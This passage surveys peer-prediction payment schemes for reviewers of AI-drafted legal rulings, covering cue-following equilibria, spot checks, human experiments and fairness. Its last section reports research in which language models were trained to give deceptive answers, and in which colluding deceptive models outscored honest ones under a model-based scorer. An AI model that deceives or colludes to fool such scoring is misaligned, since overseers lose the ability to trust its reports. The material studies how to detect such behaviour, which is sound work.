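Following a cue is an equilibrium. If her colleagues base their reports on which side won, a reviewer who reads the file will match them only by chance and earn nothing for reading it. A panel that bases its reports on length would be especially hard to catch, because it reports D exactly as often as an honest panel.

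Reporting the cue is better rewarded than reading whenever the cue's score is higher than the score for honest work minus the effort of reading. If everyone sees the cue perfectly and it appears in a share *q* of rulings, its score is 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is higher than the honest score of 0.065 whenever *q* is between about 3.4% and 96.6%, so most cues would be better rewarded even if reading took no effort.

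Giving reviewers the cases in random order doesn't help, because the cue is part of the file. Kong's determinant mechanism does even worse here. It awards an average of 0.25 points for four rulings if reviewers go by which side won, about 60 times what it gives for honest work.

Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can always make honest work more rewarding than reporting a shared, low-effort cue if the rule relies only on the reports and the organiser doesn't know the underlying probabilities. Suppose reviewers' quick impressions match exactly as often as their careful readings would. The two kinds of report then have the same statistical pattern, so any such rule pays the same for both, and skimming takes less effort. Every such rule fails for some cue, but not necessarily for every cue.

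*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a later summary by the same researchers, lets the cue reveal something about quality, as long as careful reading reveals more and the cue produces more agreement. It also notes that a large class may not settle on a single feature of an essay, but students who combine several superficial features could still arrive at similar grades.

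### Flat pay with checks

An organiser who can afford some trusted judgments can have an expert check a random share of reports and pay reviewers more for checked reports that agree with the expert. For unchecked reports, the organiser can pay either a flat fee or a peer-prediction score.

Suppose the expert is right on 95% of rulings, reading a file costs a reviewer $100 of time, and the organiser pays $5,000 per point, where the score is agreement minus accidental agreement. On a checked report, an honest reviewer averages 0.097 points, or $486, and a reviewer who looks only at which side won averages zero. If unchecked reports earn a flat fee, reading is worthwhile once the chance of a check reaches 21%, since 0.21 × $486 is just over $100.

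With peer prediction for the rest, honest reviewers average $324 on an unchecked report and cue-followers average $2,500. If *p* is the chance of a check, honest work pays the panel better than the cue only when

486*p* + 324(1 − *p*) − 100 > 2,500(1 − *p*),

which requires checking about 86% of reports. If everyone already follows the cue, the organiser must check 87% before any one reviewer would gain by starting to read.

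Peer prediction makes things worse here because it rewards reviewers for agreeing with the group, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. Under the flat fee, a reviewer's pay doesn't depend on what her colleagues do. Gao and colleagues consider mechanisms under which, when reading takes no effort and there are no checks, following the cue is an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honesty does. They prove that adding such a mechanism never reduces the number of checks needed. They also show that every suitable mechanism they knew of is of this kind, given a cue that divides cases evenly among the possible answers.

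In this comparison, Gao and colleagues hold peer prediction to a demanding standard, requiring the honest equilibrium to be at least as good for every reviewer as any other equilibrium. If the organiser were confident that the panel would settle on the honest equilibrium, peer prediction would need no checks in this example, because a reviewer with honest colleagues earns an average of $324 by reading, or $224 after the cost of her time.

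They also assume that the organiser wants to minimise checks and doesn't mind how much it gives out in rewards, and that the reward for passing a check is fixed. Both assumptions suit course grades better than cash. Finally, careful reading must predict the expert's judgment better than the cue does. If the cue predicted it equally well, no amount of checking would give anyone a reason to read carefully.

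### Checking some answers more than others

The organiser can get by with fewer checks by choosing which reports to examine. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2020) studies a scheme in which a reviewer earns a fixed reward if an expert checks her report and agrees with it, and nothing otherwise.

On the panel, a reviewer who always writes F would agree with the expert on 86% of rulings, compared with 77% for an honest reviewer. If the expert checked every report at the same rate, nobody would have a reason to read. With a $5,000 reward, the organiser can instead have about 6% of F reports and 35% of D reports checked, or 13% of all reports. Always writing F, always writing D and working honestly then all earn about $248 a case after the cost of reading, and slightly higher rates make honesty the best choice whatever colleagues do. To set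 the rates, the organiser must know how often rulings depart and how accurate everyone is.

In one of Zarkoob and colleagues' examples, three students grade each assignment. A teaching assistant would have to grade half the assignments if the checking rate were fixed, but only 18% if it depended on the students' reports.

The best scheme sometimes ignores a judgment that the assistant has already made. On the panel, an expert who reads a ruling to check one reviewer's D could also check a colleague's F without any extra reading. But only checked reports can earn the reward, so checking Fs too would make it more profitable to write F without reading the ruling, and the organiser would have to check more Ds to compensate.

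### How much checking is peer prediction worth?

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that peer prediction can replace a lot of checking. It measures a mechanism by the share of tasks an organiser would have to check against the correct answers to motivate effort equally well. A value of 0.5 means the mechanism motivates effort as well as checking half the tasks.

They simulated 50 workers and 500 tasks, with five workers on each task and four possible answers. The error rates came from real online workers' answers. Each simulated worker's pay depended on how many others she outscored. When workers made 60% of full effort, output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum were worth more than checking 60% of tasks. Correlated Agreement and two versions of mutual information were worth slightly less than checking 50%, though they improved when each worker did more tasks.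 All the mechanisms were worth little when workers made little effort, because scores based on careless colleagues' answers are mostly noise.

Output agreement did well partly because the simulation left out its main weakness. Xu and colleagues assume that workers honestly report what they perceive, and the four possible answers are roughly equally common. On the panel, where 90% of rulings are faithful, paying for agreement rewards writing F every time.

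The simulation also has no shared cue that takes little effort to see. Workers who make no effort guess independently, whereas in Gao and colleagues' model they all see the same thing. Xu and colleagues accept that such cues could be a very strong objection to peer prediction in practice. People who rate chatbot answers, for instance, can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true.

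They also object that Gao and colleagues fix the reward for passing a check, since an organiser who offers a bigger reward can check less often. They are right about the flat-fee scheme, where the required checking rate would fall from 21% to about 10% if the panel's organiser paid $10,000 a point instead of $5,000. But if the organiser used peer prediction for unchecked reports and doubled those payments too, the rate would fall only from 86% to 84%, because following the cue would also pay twice as much.

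Xu and colleagues describe one possible remedy, a mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck that also pays careful people for predicting what careless people will say. The mechanism assumes that anyone who does the work also sees what a quick glance would reveal.

### Using a later forecast as the check

If no expert is available, the organiser could score reviewers against a colleague who knows more than they do. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a scheme that would work like this on the panel:

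1. Reviewers take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, reads the file and states the chance that the ruling departs.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as a substitute for the truth and pays each earlier reviewer for moving the previous forecast towards it.
4. The last few reviewers get a flat fee instead.

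If a reviewer changes the forecast from *q*′ to *q* and the last forecast is *r*, she earns

*r* ln(*q* / *q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*′)).

A first reviewer who perceives D raises the forecast from 0.10 to 0.31. She earns 0.99 points if the last forecast is 0.90 and loses 0.23 if it is 0.02.

The flat fee is needed because a reviewer near the end could mislead the person she is scored against. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster believes 0.49 but could plausibly claim 0.99. If the next person knows almost nothing, they will repeat the 0.99, and the lie will score much better than the truth. Evidence from enough later reviewers makes such a lie unprofitable. With the panel's usual accuracy of 80%, their formula requires six later reviewers. Honest forecasting is then an equilibrium if everyone shares the same prior and their errors are independent given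 the truth.

Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so this design avoids large payments for blind agreement. But the first reviewer can still profit from a shared cue. If the panel treats a win for the member as proof of a departure, she can move the forecast from 0.10 to almost 1 and collect about 2.3 points, while everyone after her repeats it and earns nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that an organiser with enough trusted people could put them at the end. The panel would then need six experts for each ruling, although one could judge it alone.

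Lehmann doubts that self-resolving markets would work and compares them to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once ended a market on whether scientific studies would replicate before all the results were in, because the replications were taking too long, and paid traders based on the final prices. The market turned out to be right about 75% of the studies. But the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so Lehmann doesn't count this as evidence for self-resolving markets. Srinivasan and colleagues also say that their design needs testing.

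### Checking what people say about themselves

An organiser might also ask reviewers how accurate they are and pay the better ones more. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this kind of problem using students who report their own scores on a home exam. Every student wants a high grade, but the teacher can retest only a few.

Their solution is to let anyone claim a modest score without a check and to check higher claims more often. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 0.5. A student caught lying gets 0, but a check never lowers an honest student's grade. The teacher gives 0.5 to everyone who claims 0.5 or less, and checks a higher claim *t* with probability (*t* − 0.5) / *t*. A false claim of 0.9 has a 44% chance of being checked, so it earns an average of 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5, which is no more than the student would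 have got by being honest.

Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme with the same guarantees can check fewer people without inflating grades more. They calculate from the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, that a teacher could keep average inflation below 5% by checking 20% of students.

These results assume that a check reveals the student's exact ability. A legal reviewer's accuracy is harder to measure. If the organiser tested a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on 20 rulings with known answers, she would have a 37% chance of getting fewer than 16 right, and it would be unfair to treat her as a liar for that. Meir and colleagues find that noisy checks make the problem much harder. Their schemes for this case generally need more checking or more inflated grades, and have to allow negative grades.

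### When the check is another interpretation

An expert who checks a ruling also has to interpret the charter. Gao et al. and Zarkoob et al. allow for experts who make mistakes, but assume the mistakes are random. Random mistakes only make checks less effective, so the flat-fee scheme has to check 21% of reports instead of the 19% it would need with a perfect expert.

Experts may also make systematic mistakes. An expert who learned from the same manual as the misled panel would confirm the panel's errors, and one who belongs to a particular school of interpretation will reward reviewers for agreeing with that school.

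Suppose the expert thinks the charter's wording governs, and the reviewer thinks the drafters' intentions do. Under each theory, half of all rulings count as departures, and the two theories give the same verdict on 80% of rulings. Everyone applies their theory perfectly.

| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the expert | Points per check |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the expert's theory | 100% | 0.5 |
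| Applies her own theory | 80% | 0.3 |
| Reports which side won | 50% | 0 |
| Applies her own theory but swaps F and D | 20% | −0.3 |

Even an expert from the wrong school of thought gives the reviewer a strong reason to read the file and a reason not to swap the labels. But the scheme also gives her a reason to abandon her own theory, which the organiser may not want.

One solution is to tell reviewers which theory to apply and choose an expert who is good at applying it. The checks would then test a skill that the expert can judge reasonably well. Some questions hardly depend on a theory, such as whether the AI quoted the charter correctly or overlooked a clause that both parties cited. An expert's answers to those questions can come close to ground truth.

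The organiser could also ask an expert from each school to check the same rulings, and score reviewers only when the experts agree. Reviewers would earn the same whichever theory they applied, and they would still have to read every file because they couldn't tell in advance which rulings would count. On the 20% of rulings where the experts disagree, a reviewer who recognised the disagreement would have no financial reason to report one answer over the other.

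## What experiments with people have found

The theory so far assumes that reviewers work out which report pays best, or trust an organiser who tells them. Lehmann reviewed the experiments in 2024 and found limited and generally weak evidence that these payments improve honesty, partly because participants rarely understood how the payments worked.

### Players who learned to agree

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story in which three or four children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets in one type of house and 70% in the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all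 the children what they got and pays them according to their claims.

Players had to pass a quiz on the rules, and 79% of those who tried it passed. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same group. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round.

The researchers tried four payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium.

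| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim M&M's | Most common uninformative outcome | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and M&M's pay most | $0.91 | $1.50 | All claim M&M's (46% of games) | 5% |
| Matching pays the same for either sweet | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claim gummy bears (36%) | Under 4% |
| Four players, unanimity is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | All claim at random (11%) | None |
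| Four players, unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | All claim M&M's (under 2%) | None |

The last two rules use Jurca and Faltings's idea of not rewarding unanimous reports. They stopped most groups from settling on a single answer, but only 20% of players under the third rule and 16% under the fourth told the truth throughout. Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

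The fourth rule gave some players very little reason to be honest. A player who held a gummy bear and believed the others would be honest expected about 39 cents for reporting it and 37 cents for claiming M&M's. A couple of dishonest partners could easily eliminate that difference. Under the first rule, the same player expected to earn about 33 cents more by being honest than by lying, but once her partners all claimed M&M's, she earned more by claiming M&M's too.

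Besides being paid differently from the other groups, members of the flat-pay group played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Lehmann also points out that the game favoured flat pay, since players received their signals without effort, whereas a legal reviewer has to read a file to get hers. Still, the experiment shows that people who work together repeatedly can reach an uninformative equilibrium without talking to each other, which is a risk for any standing panel.

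### Claims to recognise things that don't exist

The Bayesian truth serum did better in the experiments reported in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013). Participants saw a list of names, brands and technical terms and said which ones they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was lying, careless or mistaken.

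In the first experiment, 133 people in university laboratories said which items they recognised. The researchers told some of them that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewarded honesty, and that the top third of scorers would win $25. In the comparison group, a randomly chosen third won $25. Some people in both groups also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, 117 students took part online. The researchers paid the Bayesian truth serum score on each item in cash and raised the reward for claiming recognition to 25 cents.

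| Payment | Invented items recognised, first experiment | Invented items recognised, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the answers | 20% | 24% |
| Reward for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and reward for recognition | 14% | 16% |

The serum hardly changed how many real items people said they recognised, so they weren't just denying everything. It also cancelled most of the effect of a direct payment for exaggerating. People scored with the serum spent about a minute longer on the first questionnaire, which suggests they took more care.

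In the second experiment, 54% of the people paid only according to the serum still said they recognised "interjunction", an invented language term, and 43% said they recognised *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that was never made. Weaver and Prelec think many of them confused these with "interjection" and the two real *Sister Act* films. The people who confused them were probably answering honestly, and paying for honesty can't correct mistakes that people don't know they are making.

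The serum's scores also depended on how the rest of the group behaved. In the first experiment, some people had earned money only for claiming to recognise items. When the researchers calculated scores for this group, claiming to recognise an invented item scored 0.23 on average, and denying it scored 0.08. Dishonest claims were more common than the group had predicted, so the serum would have rewarded them.

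### The formula or the promise

The researchers in the first experiment told participants that they would be rewarded for honesty, but not how the truth serum worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that it would work equally well without a formula, as long as people believed the claim. He concludes that most experiments on the truth serum test this promise rather than the formula, and that the promise produces a small but reliable improvement.

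Weaver and Prelec's second experiment offers some evidence that the payments mattered too. After each item, participants saw what they had earned. Among those who also earned money for claiming recognition, the rate of false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over 60 items. They may have made false claims for the reward at first, then found that these cost them more than they brought in.

In a third experiment, the researchers removed the promise and told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for honesty or for predictions, and they used the payments from the end of the second experiment. False claims again became less common over the course of the survey. Overall, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for people who had received the promise and 24% for people on flat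 pay. But the sample was tiny, and the comparison groups came from the earlier experiment.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, tried to separate the two explanations with much larger samples. They asked 3,854 people on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times and paid one cent for each reported head. People on ordinary pay reported 57% heads. Those told that an algorithm would detect truthfulness and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus reported 53%, so their excess over the expected 50% was a little less than half as large.

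In a similar experiment, 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. One group received only the warning, while another also saw the current score for each possible answer. Both groups reported more believable rolls than the group on ordinary pay. The reports looked slightly more honest in the group that saw the scores, but that difference could have been due to chance. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in the warning-only group may have come only from the threat.

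Coins and dice are also a poor test of the formula, which relies on people being able to infer something about others' answers from their own. A person whose coin lands on tails learns nothing about how anyone else's coin landed. Even if everyone else were honest, the formula would give her no reason to report tails, so the promise probably accounts for most of the effect.

An organiser might therefore prefer to make the promise without explaining the mathematics. Some evidence suggests that explaining a formula can even backfire. *Belief Elicitation* tested a scoring rule on questions whose correct probabilities were known, so participants did not have to guess what other people would say. When participants received clear information about their incentives, they gave false reports more than 40% of the time, and only 15% were consistently truthful.

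But the promise that honesty will be rewarded can be false when the assumptions of the Bayesian truth serum fail. Lehmann describes a survey of energy experts in which forecasting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by more than 50%, earned a high score, while forecasting a rise of 26–50% earned a negative one. An expert who expected the middle range would have scored worse by saying so. Lehmann warns that people who notice this may stop trusting such promises, and reviewers who see their pay every month would have many chances to notice.

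He also criticises the common practice, which Frank and colleagues followed, of paying only the top scorers. A truth-serum score rewards honesty on average, but someone who needs to finish in the top third may do better by gambling on a dishonest answer. On the large legal panel, for example, a correct F scores 0.07 and a correct D scores 0.85, so a reviewer trying to win a prize might report D on a ruling she thought was faithful.

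### Surveys with nothing to check against

Gao, Mao and colleagues knew which sweet each player had received, and Weaver and Prelec knew which items were invented. Frank and colleagues couldn't check individual coin flips, but they knew that about half should be tails. Other studies have used the Bayesian truth serum on questions where the researchers had nothing to check the answers against. This is closer to the panel's situation, but it makes the results much harder to interpret.

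For a survey published in 2012, researchers e-mailed 5,964 academic psychologists at American universities and asked whether they had engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The 2,155 respondents were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay them for their scores. Instead, they told one group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. They told the other group only that they would make a donation.

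The promise increased the share of respondents who admitted stopping data collection early from 15.6% to 22.5%, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted from 27.0% to 35.0%. Differences for the other eight practices were too small to rule out chance after allowing for ten comparisons. These practices included falsifying data, which 0.6% admitted in one group and 1.7% in the other.

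Few people would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed, so the extra admissions were probably honest. But the survey couldn't confirm this, and Lehmann notes a contradiction in its design. The researchers asked people to estimate how many colleagues would deny their own misconduct, yet the Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty only if those colleagues tell the truth.

*Questionable Research Practices Revisited* also disputes the survey's estimates of how common these practices are. It asked German psychologists how often they repeated each practice as well as whether they had ever done it, and its estimates were lower by orders of magnitude. It argues that admitting to a practice doesn't show how often someone does it. Even if the promise makes people more honest, a badly chosen question can still give a misleading answer.

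Questions about giving money have a better benchmark, because researchers can compare what people say with what others actually do. Weaver and Prelec found that people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. People who were told that the serum would score their answers said they would give 47%. In a similar study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. Telling students that the serum would score their answers lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and telling them that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked just as well.

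The subject closest to legal interpretation is philosophy, where people also disagree about whether there is a correct answer. Lehmann reports that one experiment with the serum changed people's responses to four of seven philosophical questions. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. The first result can't show that the new answers were more sincere, because nobody knew what the participants really thought.

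*Paying for the Truth* describes a field experiment in India in which farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would help determine who received cash prizes. This gave them a stake in the outcome, as a reviewer has who wants the expelled member reinstated. The researchers tested both payments based on later verification and peer-prediction payments. The comparison is useful for the panel, whose organiser can use only peer prediction.

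### Whether people work harder

Most of these experiments tested whether people would honestly report something they already knew, but a legal panel also needs to motivate its members to read. Lehmann singles out an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee because they measured effort and fully explained the payments.

Participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could do an unpaid extra task to see a marble from the true box. One group earned money for guessing correctly. A second group used a version of the Bayesian market, in which people bet on how many others will give a particular answer. A third group received flat pay.

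People did the most extra work when they were paid for matching an answer key and the least on flat pay. The Bayesian market, which compares people's answers, fell in between. Those who did the extra work also guessed more accurately. Participants only had to look at marbles, so it's unclear how much of the effect would remain if each signal took an hour of reading a legal file.

Karger and colleagues ran a trial with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants earned flat pay, some earned more for being close to the actual outcome, and others earned more for being close to the predictions of a separate group of experts. Both kinds of performance pay produced significantly more accurate forecasts than flat pay, with no significant difference between them. Participants scored against the experts' predictions also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those scored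 on outcomes.

This result depends on the experts, whom the researchers did score on real outcomes. It supports using a trusted colleague in place of an answer key more than it supports scoring ordinary reviewers against one another.

Evidence from working systems is encouraging but limited. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and reported similar performance. In a university course on artificial intelligence, students graded one another's quizzes more accurately when a version of the Peer Truth Serum determined their extra credit. The results don't show whether the students became more honest or tried harder.

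### Fair scores for individual reviewers

A mechanism can give everyone good incentives on average and still treat some people unfairly. A student who deserves a B would have good reason to complain about a lottery between an A and an F, even if it averaged out to a B. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) say that a mechanism has measurement integrity when each person's payment reliably reflects the quality of her reports.

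Suppose one honest reviewer on the panel is right 80% of the time and another 70%. The organiser compares each with a different honest colleague on 100 rulings. For the rule that subtracts accidental agreement, the organiser calculates each deduction from separate rulings.

| Payment rule | Chance that the 80% reviewer outscores the 70% reviewer | Chance that the 80% reviewer outscores someone who always writes F |
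|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 81% | 17% |
| Agreement minus accidental agreement | 59% | 76% |

Subtracting accidental agreement protects the panel against blind reporting, but it also adds noise, so the better of two honest reviewers scores higher only slightly more than half the time. If the organiser had an answer key and counted correct reports, the better reviewer would score higher about 95% of the time.

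Burrell and Schoenebeck found the same trade-off in peer grading. They simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four classmates' work per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in generosity and effort but always reported honestly. The researchers tested how well each mechanism's payments ranked students by the accuracy of their grading.

A simple rule produced the best ranking. It penalises a student for the squared distance between the grade she gives and the average grade for the same work. Output agreement also beat most of the more sophisticated mechanisms. Without major changes, Kong's determinant mechanism would have given every student zero, because with 11 possible grades it needs at least 22 shared cases.

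Burrell and Schoenebeck also used 10,857 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, and the five mechanisms that performed best in the simulations performed best again. However, the "true" grades came partly from instructors and partly from an algorithm that used the students' own grades, which may have helped rules that reward closeness to the average.

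Those rules were also the easiest to exploit. In the simulations, a student could raise her rank under the squared-distance rule by moving each grade halfway towards the average she expected for the class. The same strategy would make a legal panel less useful, because a reviewer who moves every verdict towards "probably faithful" hides the departures that the organiser wants to find.

The best compromise combined a payment for correlated grades with a statistical model of each student's generosity and reliability. In the simulations, one version ranked students better than output agreement did, and no strategy the researchers tried gave a student a meaningful advantage. On the real grades, it still resisted most manipulation, but its rankings weren't reliably better than output agreement's.

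Chance matters less when each person answers many questions. Shnayder and Parkes also connect fairness with how much scores vary in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, which uses three million peer assessments from the online-course platform edX. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, each person answered 60 questions, and total truth-serum scores had a correlation of −0.60 with the share of invented items that a person claimed to recognise. The three people with by far the lowest scores had all claimed to recognise many invented items. An organiser could reasonably use such scores to decide whose work to examine more closely, but a correlation of that size is too weak to justify dismissing someone on their score alone.

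## Language models as the judges being scored

An organiser could also ask language models to review rulings. Models usually answer in sentences, which can convey much more than an F or a D. For example, a reviewer might write that the exchange of letters doesn't count because clause 4 defines a hearing as a meeting in person. But the mechanisms so far rely on the probabilities of a few possible reports, and nobody can list the probability of every paragraph a colleague might write.

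A language model can fill that gap because it assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and these multiply to give a probability for a whole paragraph. The organiser can use one model to calculate how likely a colleague's paragraph is, first without showing it the paragraph being scored and then after showing it.

### Scoring one text by how well it predicts another

Call the paragraph being scored the source and the colleague's paragraph the target. The source earns

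score = log P(target | source) − log P(target),

where a third model, the expert, supplies both probabilities. Suppose the expert gives the target a probability of one in a million at first and one in 50,000 after reading the source. The source has made the target 20 times as likely, so it scores ln 20, or about 3.0. A vague source, such as "the ruling is well reasoned", would barely change the probability and would score close to zero.

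With one-letter reports, this is the logarithmic peer-prediction score minus a baseline. On the panel, a D scores 0.39 if the colleague also reports D and −0.18 if she reports F. Honest reviewers average 0.0135, which is the mutual information between their reports. A reviewer can't affect the baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change which report is best for her.

In an earlier paper, *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored reviews of scientific papers and local businesses. They prove that working hard and reporting honestly is approximately an equilibrium if the model's predictions are accurate enough. Two reviews can resemble each other just because both repeat the paper's abstract. In a second version of the mechanism, they give the model the abstract before it makes either prediction, so a review earns credit only for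 what it adds to the abstract.

The panel's organiser could do the same with a summary of the dispute. Suppose the summary alone raises the target's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000. A source that only repeats the summary would then score zero instead of 2.3, while the better source above would still score about 0.7. This partly answers Gao and colleagues' objection about shared cues that take little effort to notice, but it removes only the cues in the summary, which would cover which side won but probably not how polished the ruling was.

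Lu and colleagues tested both versions on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score, and using GPT-3.5 lowered it further. The version that used the abstract penalised the AI reviews more. The test shows that the scores can distinguish between human, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reviews, but not that higher-scoring criticisms were correct. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are also now several generations old.

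Sometimes an organiser wants a simpler report from someone with a detailed opinion. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, ask for rankings, which are common in conference reviewing and in the human feedback used to train chatbots. A panel reviewer might rank five rulings from most to least faithful, and her score would depend on how many pairs she and a randomly chosen colleague put in the same order. Under a broad class of assumptions about reviewers' opinions, an honest ranking gives her the best chance of reaching any given score, so she should be honest even if she dislikes risk. But the organiser couldn't learn from a ranking how many of the five rulings depart from the charter.

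### A small model scoring larger ones

Qiu and colleagues use the text score to evaluate and train language models. The participating models take turns as source and target, and one or more separate experts make the predictions. Before predicting, an expert sees three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, which show how the two tend to relate.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers and predictions are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. As with Kong and Schoenebeck's payments, the average score is mutual information, and altering an answer can't increase it. Their second theorem doesn't assume a shared prior, but it can require thousands of participants and experts, as the example of the two schools showed.

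These guarantees cover one participant who departs from honesty while everyone else remains honest, but not a group that colludes. The first theorem compares honesty with other equilibria, but only if the experts understand what strategies the participants are using. If an expert still assumed the panel was honest, two reviewers who always wrote D would average 0.39 points a case, compared with 0.0135 for honest work.

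Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, philosophy and law. The questions came from existing benchmarks with known answers. The researchers used those answers only after scoring, to measure accuracy, a check the legal panel's organiser could not make.

In the training experiment, the researchers first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on grades from a judge model, which reads each answer and rates it from 1 to 10, worked less well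 even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result is impressive, but the second theorem can't explain it, because four participants and one expert are far too few for its guarantee to apply. Only one of the four participants had instructions to deceive, so the experiment also had an honest majority.

Other experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from false but convincing ones. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can predict the target's answer almost unaided, but a weak one has to rely on the source, so a misleading source harms its prediction more and loses more points.

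Telling honest models from deceptive ones is easier than telling whether a particular answer is right. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers. The participating models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
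| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so an organiser would still need some trusted answers.

They also point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Interpreting a charter is probably more like the humanities than mathematics.

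Collusion also caused problems. When at least two of four participants gave deceptive answers, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive participants above the honest ones. A much smaller expert still scored the honest participants higher when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed when three were.

### When models make the same mistakes

Models can also agree on wrong answers without any attempt to deceive. They learn from much of the same text, so a panel of models may share mistakes, as the misled panel did, and comparing their reports could not reveal those mistakes.

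*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Forecasting may exaggerate the correlation, since a surprising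 event makes every forecaster wrong.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging the *k* judgments reduces random error only as much as averaging this smaller number of independent judgments would.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges |
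|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.391 (Kohli) | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.771 (average in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At the correlation Kohli reports, a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The whole panel got 72.0% of the questions right, and its best member 71.8%. Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than a majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on tasks like these, though the estimate treats people as interchangeable.

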